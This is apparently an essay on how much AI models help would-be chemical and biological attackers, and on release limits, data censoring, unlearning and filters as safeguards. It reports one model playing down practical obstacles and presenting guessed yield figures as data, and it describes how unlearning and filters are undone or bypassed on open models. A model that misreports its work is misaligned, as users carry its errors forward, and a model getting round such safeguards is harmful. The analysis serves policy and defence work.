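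Researchers have also begun to check how well companies document such tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from that spring, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against a reporting framework called STREAM. Better documentation would help outsiders interpret the biological results, but companies would need to run more chemical tests before it could do the same for chemistry.

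In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what biological result would put a model over its upper threshold. Chemistry is even further behind, because there are hardly any evaluation scores to debate.

### Trials of people with and without AI

Biology has several controlled trials, in which researchers give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare how they do. This method is better than giving the model an exam, because the results of an exam don't show what a person could do with the model's help.

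In the largest laboratory trial of novices, held in the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps of working with a virus's genes. About 5% of the people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced it by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

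Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller trial in which ten novices tried to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. They also found no significant difference, but a trial this small was unlikely to find one. With five people in each group, one group would have needed at least four more successes than the other to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

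AI makes much more difference when the work is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices sets of biology questions, and those with language models were about four times as accurate as those without. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. They did worse than the models alone, which suggests that they sometimes overruled good advice.

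Trials of attack planning have also shown larger gains from AI as the models improved. In 2024, RAND found no significant difference between plans people wrote with and without AI. OpenAI's trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students that year found accuracy gains of less than one point out of ten, which could have been due to chance. By 2026, biologists in an Anthropic trial scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, though even their best plans weren't fully workable.

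The evidence for uplift in biology is strong for written tasks but weak for laboratory work. The laboratory result is also out of date, because Hong's participants used models from mid-2025 and nobody has published a trial of the same size with the far more capable models of late 2026.

In Scale AI's written chemistry test, a language model's help raised the scores of people with chemistry degrees by about half. That is a smaller proportional gain than Zhang and Knight's novices made, but people with a relevant degree start with more knowledge and have less to gain. No one seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial of AI help in chemistry, so no direct measurement shows whether AI adds more or less uplift in chemistry than in biology.

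### Where in the work AI could help

Making any weapon involves having an idea, planning the work, dealing with problems and producing enough to do harm. AI could help a lot at one stage and hardly at all at another.

MegaSyn was impressive at coming up with ideas, but that is the step where a chemical attacker needs the least help. General-purpose models are weaker at coming up with ideas. Testers of Mythos 5.1 told Anthropic that it rarely produced anything new and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.

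The best evidence of uplift is in planning. The same testers found the model very strong at logistics and at reviewing the scientific literature. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's graders as estimating that teams in a later exercise would have needed 15 working days without Mythos 5.2 to reproduce what they had done with it in 16 hours. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most of this evidence comes from biology, but searching papers and organising a project are much the same in chemistry, so the uplift in planning probably carries over.

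Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed. Three of OpenAI's four "High" tests measure it directly, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one such test on which a model outscored 94% of the virologists who took it. The companies' cards include no equivalent test for chemistry. This omission is awkward because Aum Shinrikyo's chemists knew what they wanted to make and were held back by practical failures.

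Scaling up matters more in chemistry than in biology because poisons, unlike pathogens, don't multiply. The little evidence available suggests that models are unreliable at it. Testers of Mythos 5.1 reported that it made errors of a factor of ten or more when scaling quantities and gave yield figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic adds that the model tended to play down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users carried its errors forward unless they knew enough to object.

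For now, this protects against novices more than against experts. It also means that nobody has properly tested the stage that a large chemical attack most depends on, so an improvement there could go unnoticed.

MCNAIR points out that Anthropic already assumes several of its models can help people with basic training make known weapons, so its assessment concentrates on whether the models can replace or speed up expert researchers. That focus makes sense for biology, where the worst case is a new pathogen. In chemistry, the people most likely to gain from AI are amateurs trying to make something well known, and testing is moving away from measuring how much AI helps them.

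### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer much of this question with a randomised trial covering both fields. They would recruit people with some scientific training but little laboratory experience, and randomly assign each person to chemistry or biology, with or without the best available AI model. The chemistry groups might make and purify a harmless medicine, correct a procedure that had gone wrong, and then repeat the work at a larger scale. The biology groups would do equally hard tasks with harmless microbes. Assessors who didn't know which participants had used AI would judge the results.

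Weapons specialists should choose tasks that test the relevant skills without resembling the production of any agent. Researchers should then run a pilot study and adjust the difficulty until about the same share of unaided people succeed in each field. Otherwise, a difference in uplift might only mean that one set of tasks was easier.

A trial to test whether AI helps in chemistry at all would be fairly cheap to run. If 20% of people succeeded without AI and 40% with it, a trial with about 80 people in each of the two chemistry groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would be about as big as Hong's.

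Comparing the two fields takes many more participants than studying one, because researchers have to estimate how much AI's effect differs between them. If AI raised success from 20% to 40% in biology but from 20% to 30% in chemistry, they would need about 600 people in each of four groups, or 2,400 in total. Scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure would reduce that number. A sensible funder would pay for the chemistry half first, since biology already has some results.

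Specialised tools need a different experiment, because the doubt about MegaSyn was whether its predictions were right. Researchers could ask a molecular design model for substances with some harmless property, such as a particular colour, then synthesise a random sample of its suggestions and measure how many have that property. They would do the same with substances proposed by experienced chemists. If the model did no better than the chemists, von Csefalvay's case would look stronger. If it did much better, the critics would have to rely more on the claim that nobody needs a new poison.

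Either result would go out of date as quickly as Hong's did, so a funder would do better to pay for a smaller trial every year than for one perfect trial.

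## Would release limits work in chemistry, and what would they cost?

Even if a chemistry model would help a poisoner, restricting it makes sense only if the restriction keeps it from such people and the burden on everyone else is acceptable. Both conditions are doubtful in chemistry, because a competent programmer can often build a replacement, and the data used to train a dangerous model are often the same data used to keep people safe.

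### What toxicity data are for

A model that predicts toxicity is mainly a safety tool, with uses well beyond drug discovery. Employers need toxicity data to choose gloves and ventilation, doctors need it to treat poisoning, and environmental agencies need it to set limits for pesticides in rivers.

After the Bhopal leak in 1984, doctors knew little about the gas their patients had breathed or how to treat them. Two years later, the US Congress passed a law that requires factories to tell local officials and residents about the hazardous chemicals they hold.

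The European Union goes further. Its main chemicals law, REACH, generally requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it and supply safety data. The requirements increase with the tonnage, and the European Chemicals Agency publishes much of the information online. REACH also treats animal tests as a last resort and, under certain conditions, accepts predictions from computer models instead. A rule that kept toxicity data from model developers would work against REACH, which makes companies produce the data and encourages them to use the models.

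The OPCW's advisers on AI expect these models to become more useful. Software could draft the safety sheets that tell workers how to handle a chemical, and regulators could use predictions to decide which new substances need detailed testing. The advisers also want such predictions for the OPCW itself. Little public information exists about the nerve agents that member states added to Schedule 1 in 2020. This secrecy may have kept some attackers away from those agents, but it has also made it harder for the OPCW to choose suitable detectors and protective equipment for its inspectors.

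The viral sequences that Evo 2's developers left out are easier to do without than toxicity data. A researcher who works on crops, gut bacteria or inherited diseases may never need a model trained on viruses that infect people. Vaccine researchers may need one, but they are a fairly small group, and a developer could give them a separate version through managed access. Toxicity, however, matters to anyone who develops a medicine, pesticide, dye or food additive.

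Deciding which chemical data to remove is also harder, because toxicity varies in degree and depends on dose. A developer could leave out only the most toxic substances, but some of those are medicines, including cancer drugs that work by killing cells. A model trained without highly toxic molecules may also rate new ones as safer than they are. In an invented example, a company screens 1,000 candidates, 50 of them highly toxic. If a model trained on all the data identifies 45 of the 50 and one trained without the most toxic substances identifies 30, the number missed rises from 5 to 20. Later tests would probably identify most of those 20, but laboratory staff would already have handled them.

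### Could an attacker build a replacement?

Chemical models are often small, and Campbell, Herington and White (2023) point out in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* that people can train capable ones on consumer hardware.

The data and code are easy to find too. *Emergent Steering Beyond Endpoint Alignment in Chemical Reaction Models* (2026), which analyses how reaction models work, uses two public reaction datasets and three already-released programs. It acknowledges that better analysis could indirectly help someone plan a harmful synthesis. But if the next developer of a similar program kept it private, an attacker could still use these three.

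Some developers treat the difficulty of safeguarding open models as a reason not to try. *KnowMol* (2025), which presents an open language model for chemistry, reports in its checklist that it has no safeguards beyond a hope that users will follow the licences, and explains that open release makes comprehensive safeguards difficult. This is more candid than claiming there is no risk. But the developers chose open release, and they could have considered safeguards first.

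How easily someone can replace a model depends on who they are. Campbell and colleagues divide attackers into three groups: laypeople with only consumer products, committed individuals or small groups with some equipment and knowledge, such as Aum Shinrikyo, and states. A state can rebuild almost any model. A layperson may not be able to train one or judge its predictions, although they noted in 2023 that language models could already write the code, and language models have improved a lot since. Limits on release therefore have the most potential against laypeople and small groups.

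Models trained on private data are much harder to replace. A drug company may have decades of unpublished test results, and an outsider can't reproduce a model trained on them without getting the results first.

Developers can also take the replacement argument too far. Each can truthfully say that a new model adds little to those already online, but small additions accumulate. If ten releases in a row each cut the remaining work of some harmful task by 10%, only about 35% of the original work is left (0.9¹⁰).

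Much of this applies to biology as well. Biologists keep most of their sequences and protein structures in public databases, and some of their most useful tools are tiny. ProteinMPNN, a popular protein-design model, has fewer than two million parameters, and a hobbyist with a good graphics card could train something similar. The largest version of Evo 2, by contrast, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 2,000 specialised processors, which a small group could not afford. But they released the weights, so an attacker would only have to train the finished model further on the missing viral data, which would cost far less.

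The replacement argument therefore depends more on a model's size and data than on its subject. It counts against restricting small tools in either field. It is weakest for the few models that are very expensive to train, and more of these are in biology. Biologists therefore have a better reason than chemists to withhold some weights, but the argument doesn't support the stricter expectations for small protein-design tools.

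### Deleting or blurring the dangerous data

Campbell and colleagues wanted a narrower limit that would let chemists share a dataset while making it less useful for designing poisons. They concentrated on the data because the two other places they considered intervening had drawbacks. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs are simple, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch them off. Changes to the model itself don't stop somebody from training a new one.

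Suppose a research group wants to share 10,000 molecules with a measured property for each, and considers those above a certain value sensitive. It could delete the sensitive entries, but a model trained on the rest might still extrapolate to them. Campbell and colleagues tried keeping the sensitive entries and adding random errors, either to the measured values or to the descriptions of the molecules. They wanted any model trained on the data to have a much larger average squared error for sensitive molecules than for the others.

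That error has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average prediction minus the true value, and variance is how much predictions scatter across models trained on different samples. If the true value is 5, predictions of 3, 5 and 7 have no bias and a variance of about 2.7. Predictions of 2, 2 and 2 have no variance, but their bias is −3, so the squared error is 9. In theory, errors in the measured values should only add scatter. Errors in the descriptions should also flatten the predictions, so the model underestimates extreme values.

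The researchers tested this on a simple curve, on artificial data with 50 input variables, and on real molecules. The first two tests broadly matched the theory. For real molecules they used lipophilicity, which is how much more readily a substance dissolves in an oily solvent than in water, and tried four cut-offs for what counted as sensitive. Adding errors to the measured values helped little. Adding errors to the descriptions worked, but deleting the sensitive entries also generally did well. The main advantage of adding errors was that the researchers could adjust the strength of the effect.

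Deletion's success is encouraging because the method is simple enough for any research group to use. But lipophilicity is much simpler than toxicity, which can arise in many ways, so the result may not carry over. The experiment also didn't include an attacker who looks for the missing values elsewhere. Neither method can remove a toxicity value from a public database that people have already copied.

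Even if the method worked completely, it would make predictions worse for the molecules that safety officers most need to know about. Campbell and colleagues recognised this, and said that toxicity data should generally stay available and that accurate predictors help to prevent accidental harm. Their approach is best suited to a small set of unpublished, unusually dangerous measurements that few people need for safety work.

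### Making a language model forget

Researchers have tried removing dangerous knowledge from general-purpose models after training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released a set of multiple-choice questions to measure how much of this knowledge a model has. Academics and consultants wrote the questions about material close to the dangerous parts of each field, at a cost of more than $200,000. They then removed any question an expert considered sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two extra specialists checked every question in those fields.

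The question set has since become slightly smaller. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023, since updated) gives the later total, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the later biology and chemistry counts. The later cybersecurity figure is the total minus those two counts.

| Field | Questions in an early version | Questions later | Did Li and colleagues try to remove the knowledge? |
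|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | Yes |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | No |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | |

Li and colleagues used a method called unlearning. They showed a model dangerous text and adjusted its weights until its internal activity resembled that of a model responding as a novice. At the same time, they penalised any change in how it processed ordinary text from Wikipedia, so it would keep its general knowledge.

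For the smaller of the two models tested, the biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its college biology score hardly changed. But its score on a basic virology test dropped from 52.4% to 22.9%, so a student could no longer have used the model to study virology.

The researchers left chemistry out because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They thought that biology contains some mainly offensive knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, that developers could remove without much harm to other work. This is a rare case of researchers considering a safeguard for chemistry and explaining why they didn't use it. Their reason was the possible damage to the model's abilities rather than scale,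 treaties or a lack of specialists.

The virology result makes Li and colleagues' caution about chemistry reasonable, since a similar attempt in chemistry might have erased basic toxicology. Nearly a third of the chemistry questions in the early version also cover general knowledge about substances and their properties, which is hard to separate from ordinary chemistry. But Li and colleagues didn't run the experiment, so their choice rests on judgement. A developer might also be able to remove some of the history of chemical weapons programmes with just as little loss of other knowledge.

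Unlearning also does little for open-weight models. When Li and colleagues further trained a treated model on cybersecurity text, the training restored the knowledge they had removed. They recommend the method mainly for models that stay on a developer's servers, with the full version available to approved users such as virologists.

Open-weight models can now answer many questions on this material. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives WMDP scores for four of them, ranging from about 65% to 77% in chemistry and from 78% to 86% in biology. One of the four, gpt-oss-120b, scored 73% in chemistry even though OpenAI had filtered its training data to remove CBRN material. The filter may still have removed more dangerous details, but these scores would not show that because WMDP deliberately excludes such details.

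The set is still used for chemistry. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports results on the 408 chemistry questions but warns that the results don't show whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

*Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* describes a different approach: SciGuard, an AI agent that checks requests before answering them or passing them to chemistry tools. It made GPT-4 much less likely to answer the WMDP chemistry questions correctly. On 200 general questions, SciGuard scored 85.5%, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 alone, a difference of only four questions. So a filter on a hosted system may not make it much less useful to ordinary users, at least for general questions. But someone who downloads the chemistry tools can run them without SciGuard.

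### What the OPCW's advisers asked for

The OPCW's AI advisers finished their report in March 2026. Half of its 16 recommendations are about how the organisation itself could use AI, for example to process declarations or train inspectors. Three others deal more directly with the developers and users of chemistry models.

- *A list of vendors.* The OPCW would keep track of who offers AI tools for planning syntheses, paying special attention to public tools that don't check their users, and would talk to the vendors about the risks.
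- *Outreach to developers and journals.* It would build partnerships with AI researchers, chemists and scientific publishers, so that more developers know about the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- *Indicators of misuse.* It would work with member states on a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries or sensitive requests through anonymous accounts.

The list of vendors could help most in the short term, because nobody can talk to developers without knowing who they are. It would also show how common safeguards are among chemical tools, which current counts can't show. But if the OPCW published the full list, an attacker could look up which tools don't check their users, so the organisation might need to keep part of it private.

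Outreach addresses the shortage of people and institutions in chemistry. A journal editor could achieve more by asking every author of a molecule generator for a short misuse assessment than by using a checklist that lets authors deny any risk in one line.

A more basic limitation of the indicators is that nobody else sees the queries when a model runs on a private laptop. Some of the proposed signs also describe ordinary work. One is the rapid design of new compounds without a clear commercial or research reason. A drug chemist who designs hundreds of molecules a day may not want to tell a software vendor why.

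The report suggests identity checks, filters and pre-release tests to vendors, but none of the 16 recommendations requires them. The OPCW's own experts drew these examples largely from work on biology, which suggests that little comparable work exists in chemistry.

The advisers don't ask developers to withhold weights or toxicity data, or governments to license models or require testing. They do suggest that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards, which vendors could presumably choose to meet. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slides about the report, calls the report's analysis "policy-neutral" and leaves political questions to the director-general and the member states. The advisers may have left out stricter limits because these were outside their task, so people on either side should be careful about citing the omission as support.

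Even these modest proposals need staff. The advisers recommend hiring data scientists and software engineers, but the OPCW is pausing operations for lack of money.

### Three options compared

Governments, funders and developers could leave chemistry's norms as they are, add checks only to tools that run on a developer's own servers, or add those checks and also limit the release of weights and data. The table compares these options across Campbell and colleagues' groups of attackers. General-purpose models would keep their existing safeguards under all three.

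| | No change | Checks on hosted tools only | Limits on weights and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a layperson | None | Blocks the easiest route | Also blocks new open tools |
| Effect on a skilled small group | None | Small, because they can run an open tool | Some, if the model is hard to rebuild |
| Effect on a state | None | Almost none | Almost none |
| Who carries the burden | Possible victims | Vendors and the users of hosted tools | Most people who work on chemicals, especially academics and small firms |

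Making no change places no new burden on researchers, and it is the right choice if chemistry models add almost nothing to an attacker's abilities. But nobody has measured how much they add, and this option doesn't include any effort to measure it.

Checks on hosted tools would mostly affect people who can't install and run scientific software themselves. That group is shrinking as AI agents get better at installing and running it for them. The checks would still leave a record for investigators, and they would cover commercial planning services and cloud laboratories, which take the least skill to use.

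Most people at a university or company would only have to log in and state their purpose. The burden would be heavier for independent researchers and for chemists at institutions that a vendor doesn't recognise. Some drug companies would object to a vendor keeping records of their unpublished molecules, so the vendor would have to offer a version that those companies could run on their own machines, and check who receives it.

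Limits on weights and data would hinder more attackers but require much more work. Suppose that 5,000 researchers want a toxicity model and each spends two hours applying for access. That is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, not counting the time needed to review the applications. Two people testing the model for two weeks before release would spend about 160 hours, however many people later downloaded it. Testing is therefore a quick first step under any of the options, and the results could show which few models justify the work of controlling access.

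Chemistry already has a precedent for controlling access to information without making it secret. Federal reading rooms in the US hold the government's estimates of the damage a worst-case accident at a chemical plant could do. Visitors must show identification, and they can take notes but not copies. This lets residents learn about the plant next door but makes it harder for someone to compile a national list of targets.

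Release limits could work for a few chemistry models and datasets. The best candidates are models that are good at proposing highly toxic, unlisted molecules, that outsiders couldn't easily rebuild, and that have no open equivalent. A routine solubility predictor meets none of these conditions. A toxicity model trained on public data might meet one, and keeping it open would usually do more good than harm. A molecule generator trained on a defence laboratory's unpublished measurements could meet all three.

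A developer who isn't sure whether to publish a new model's weights could host the model for six months, watch how people use it and then decide. That would delay other researchers. The main obstacle for a university group is probably money, because it can post the weights online for free but would have to pay for a server and someone to run it. A funder who wanted more caution in chemistry could start by covering those costs.
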